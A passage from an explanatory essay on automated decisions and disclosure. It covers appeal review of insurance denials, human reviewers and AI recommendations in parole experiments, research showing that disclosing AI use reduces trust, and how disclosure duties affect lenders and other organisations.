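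The insurer decides the first appeal. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no automatic outside review. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested insurers check their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will see them, which may help explain why Medicare Advantage has the highest reversal rate. The three markets also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, automatic review has an advantage over a right to a further appeal because it doesn't depend on the patient to act. Marketplace customers took only about 4% of upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

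A study cited by Wang and colleagues found that even reviewers who don't simply defer to the software can make its decisions less accurate when they intervene. Better information might help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts made parole decisions with and without an AI system's recommendation, and the researchers tested whether explanations about fairness changed those decisions. According to the title, the explanations improved fairness. Nobody's release depended on this laboratory exercise, so parole boards may respond differently. But it raises the possibility that an explanation helps more when given to the reviewer than when sent to the affected person. If the officer reviewing Maria's case could see which employer had reported the wages, she might find the mistake even if Maria had not understood the letter.

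### Does disclosure cost trust?

Organisations may fear that people will trust them less if they admit to using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people do trust someone less after learning that the person used AI for a work task. The result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann report that different wording did not prevent the loss of trust, and that it made no difference whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate.

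These experiments were about people whom others expect to do their own work, such as supervisors and professors. The findings probably apply best to a police officer who used AI to draft a report, or a recruiter who seemed to have read every application. They apply less well to a bank, because few borrowers think a banker personally reviews each card application. Borrowers also need different things from a lender than students need from a professor, and they can benefit from a notice that makes them more suspicious.

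In a piece for the University of Arizona, the researchers say that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. They do not know whether the loss of trust after disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common. Even if it lasts, it is a weak argument for secrecy in decisions about individuals, because an organisation does not deserve trust that depends on people not knowing how it treats them.

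### Effects on the organisation

A disclosure duty could improve decisions even if nobody read the disclosures. A lender that must write down its reasons may find that it can't defend one of them and stop using that factor before it refuses anyone. *Consumer Rights to Know Regarding Adverse Action* (2017), a post on a credit law blog, argues similarly that under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that cannot give a plausible reason for a refusal has a problem, although the applicant has no guarantee of relief.

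Having to describe a system could plausibly lead organisations to change or drop it, but there seems to be no systematic study of how often this happens. Houston's school district agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores they couldn't check, but only after a lawsuit. Some New York employers reacted to bad audit results by keeping the audits private. Publication may also achieve little if nobody acts on it. The US government has collected marketplace insurers' denial figures for years, but as of March 2026 it had not used them to supervise insurers, according to KFF.

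Surveys of affected people can't measure how often a disclosure duty leads lenders to remove bad factors from their models, because applicants never learn about factors removed before they applied. A regulator could instead ask lenders for earlier versions of their models and their reasons for dropping particular factors. If lenders often said they dropped a factor because they could not explain it to customers, the duty would be protecting even people who never read their disclosure letters.
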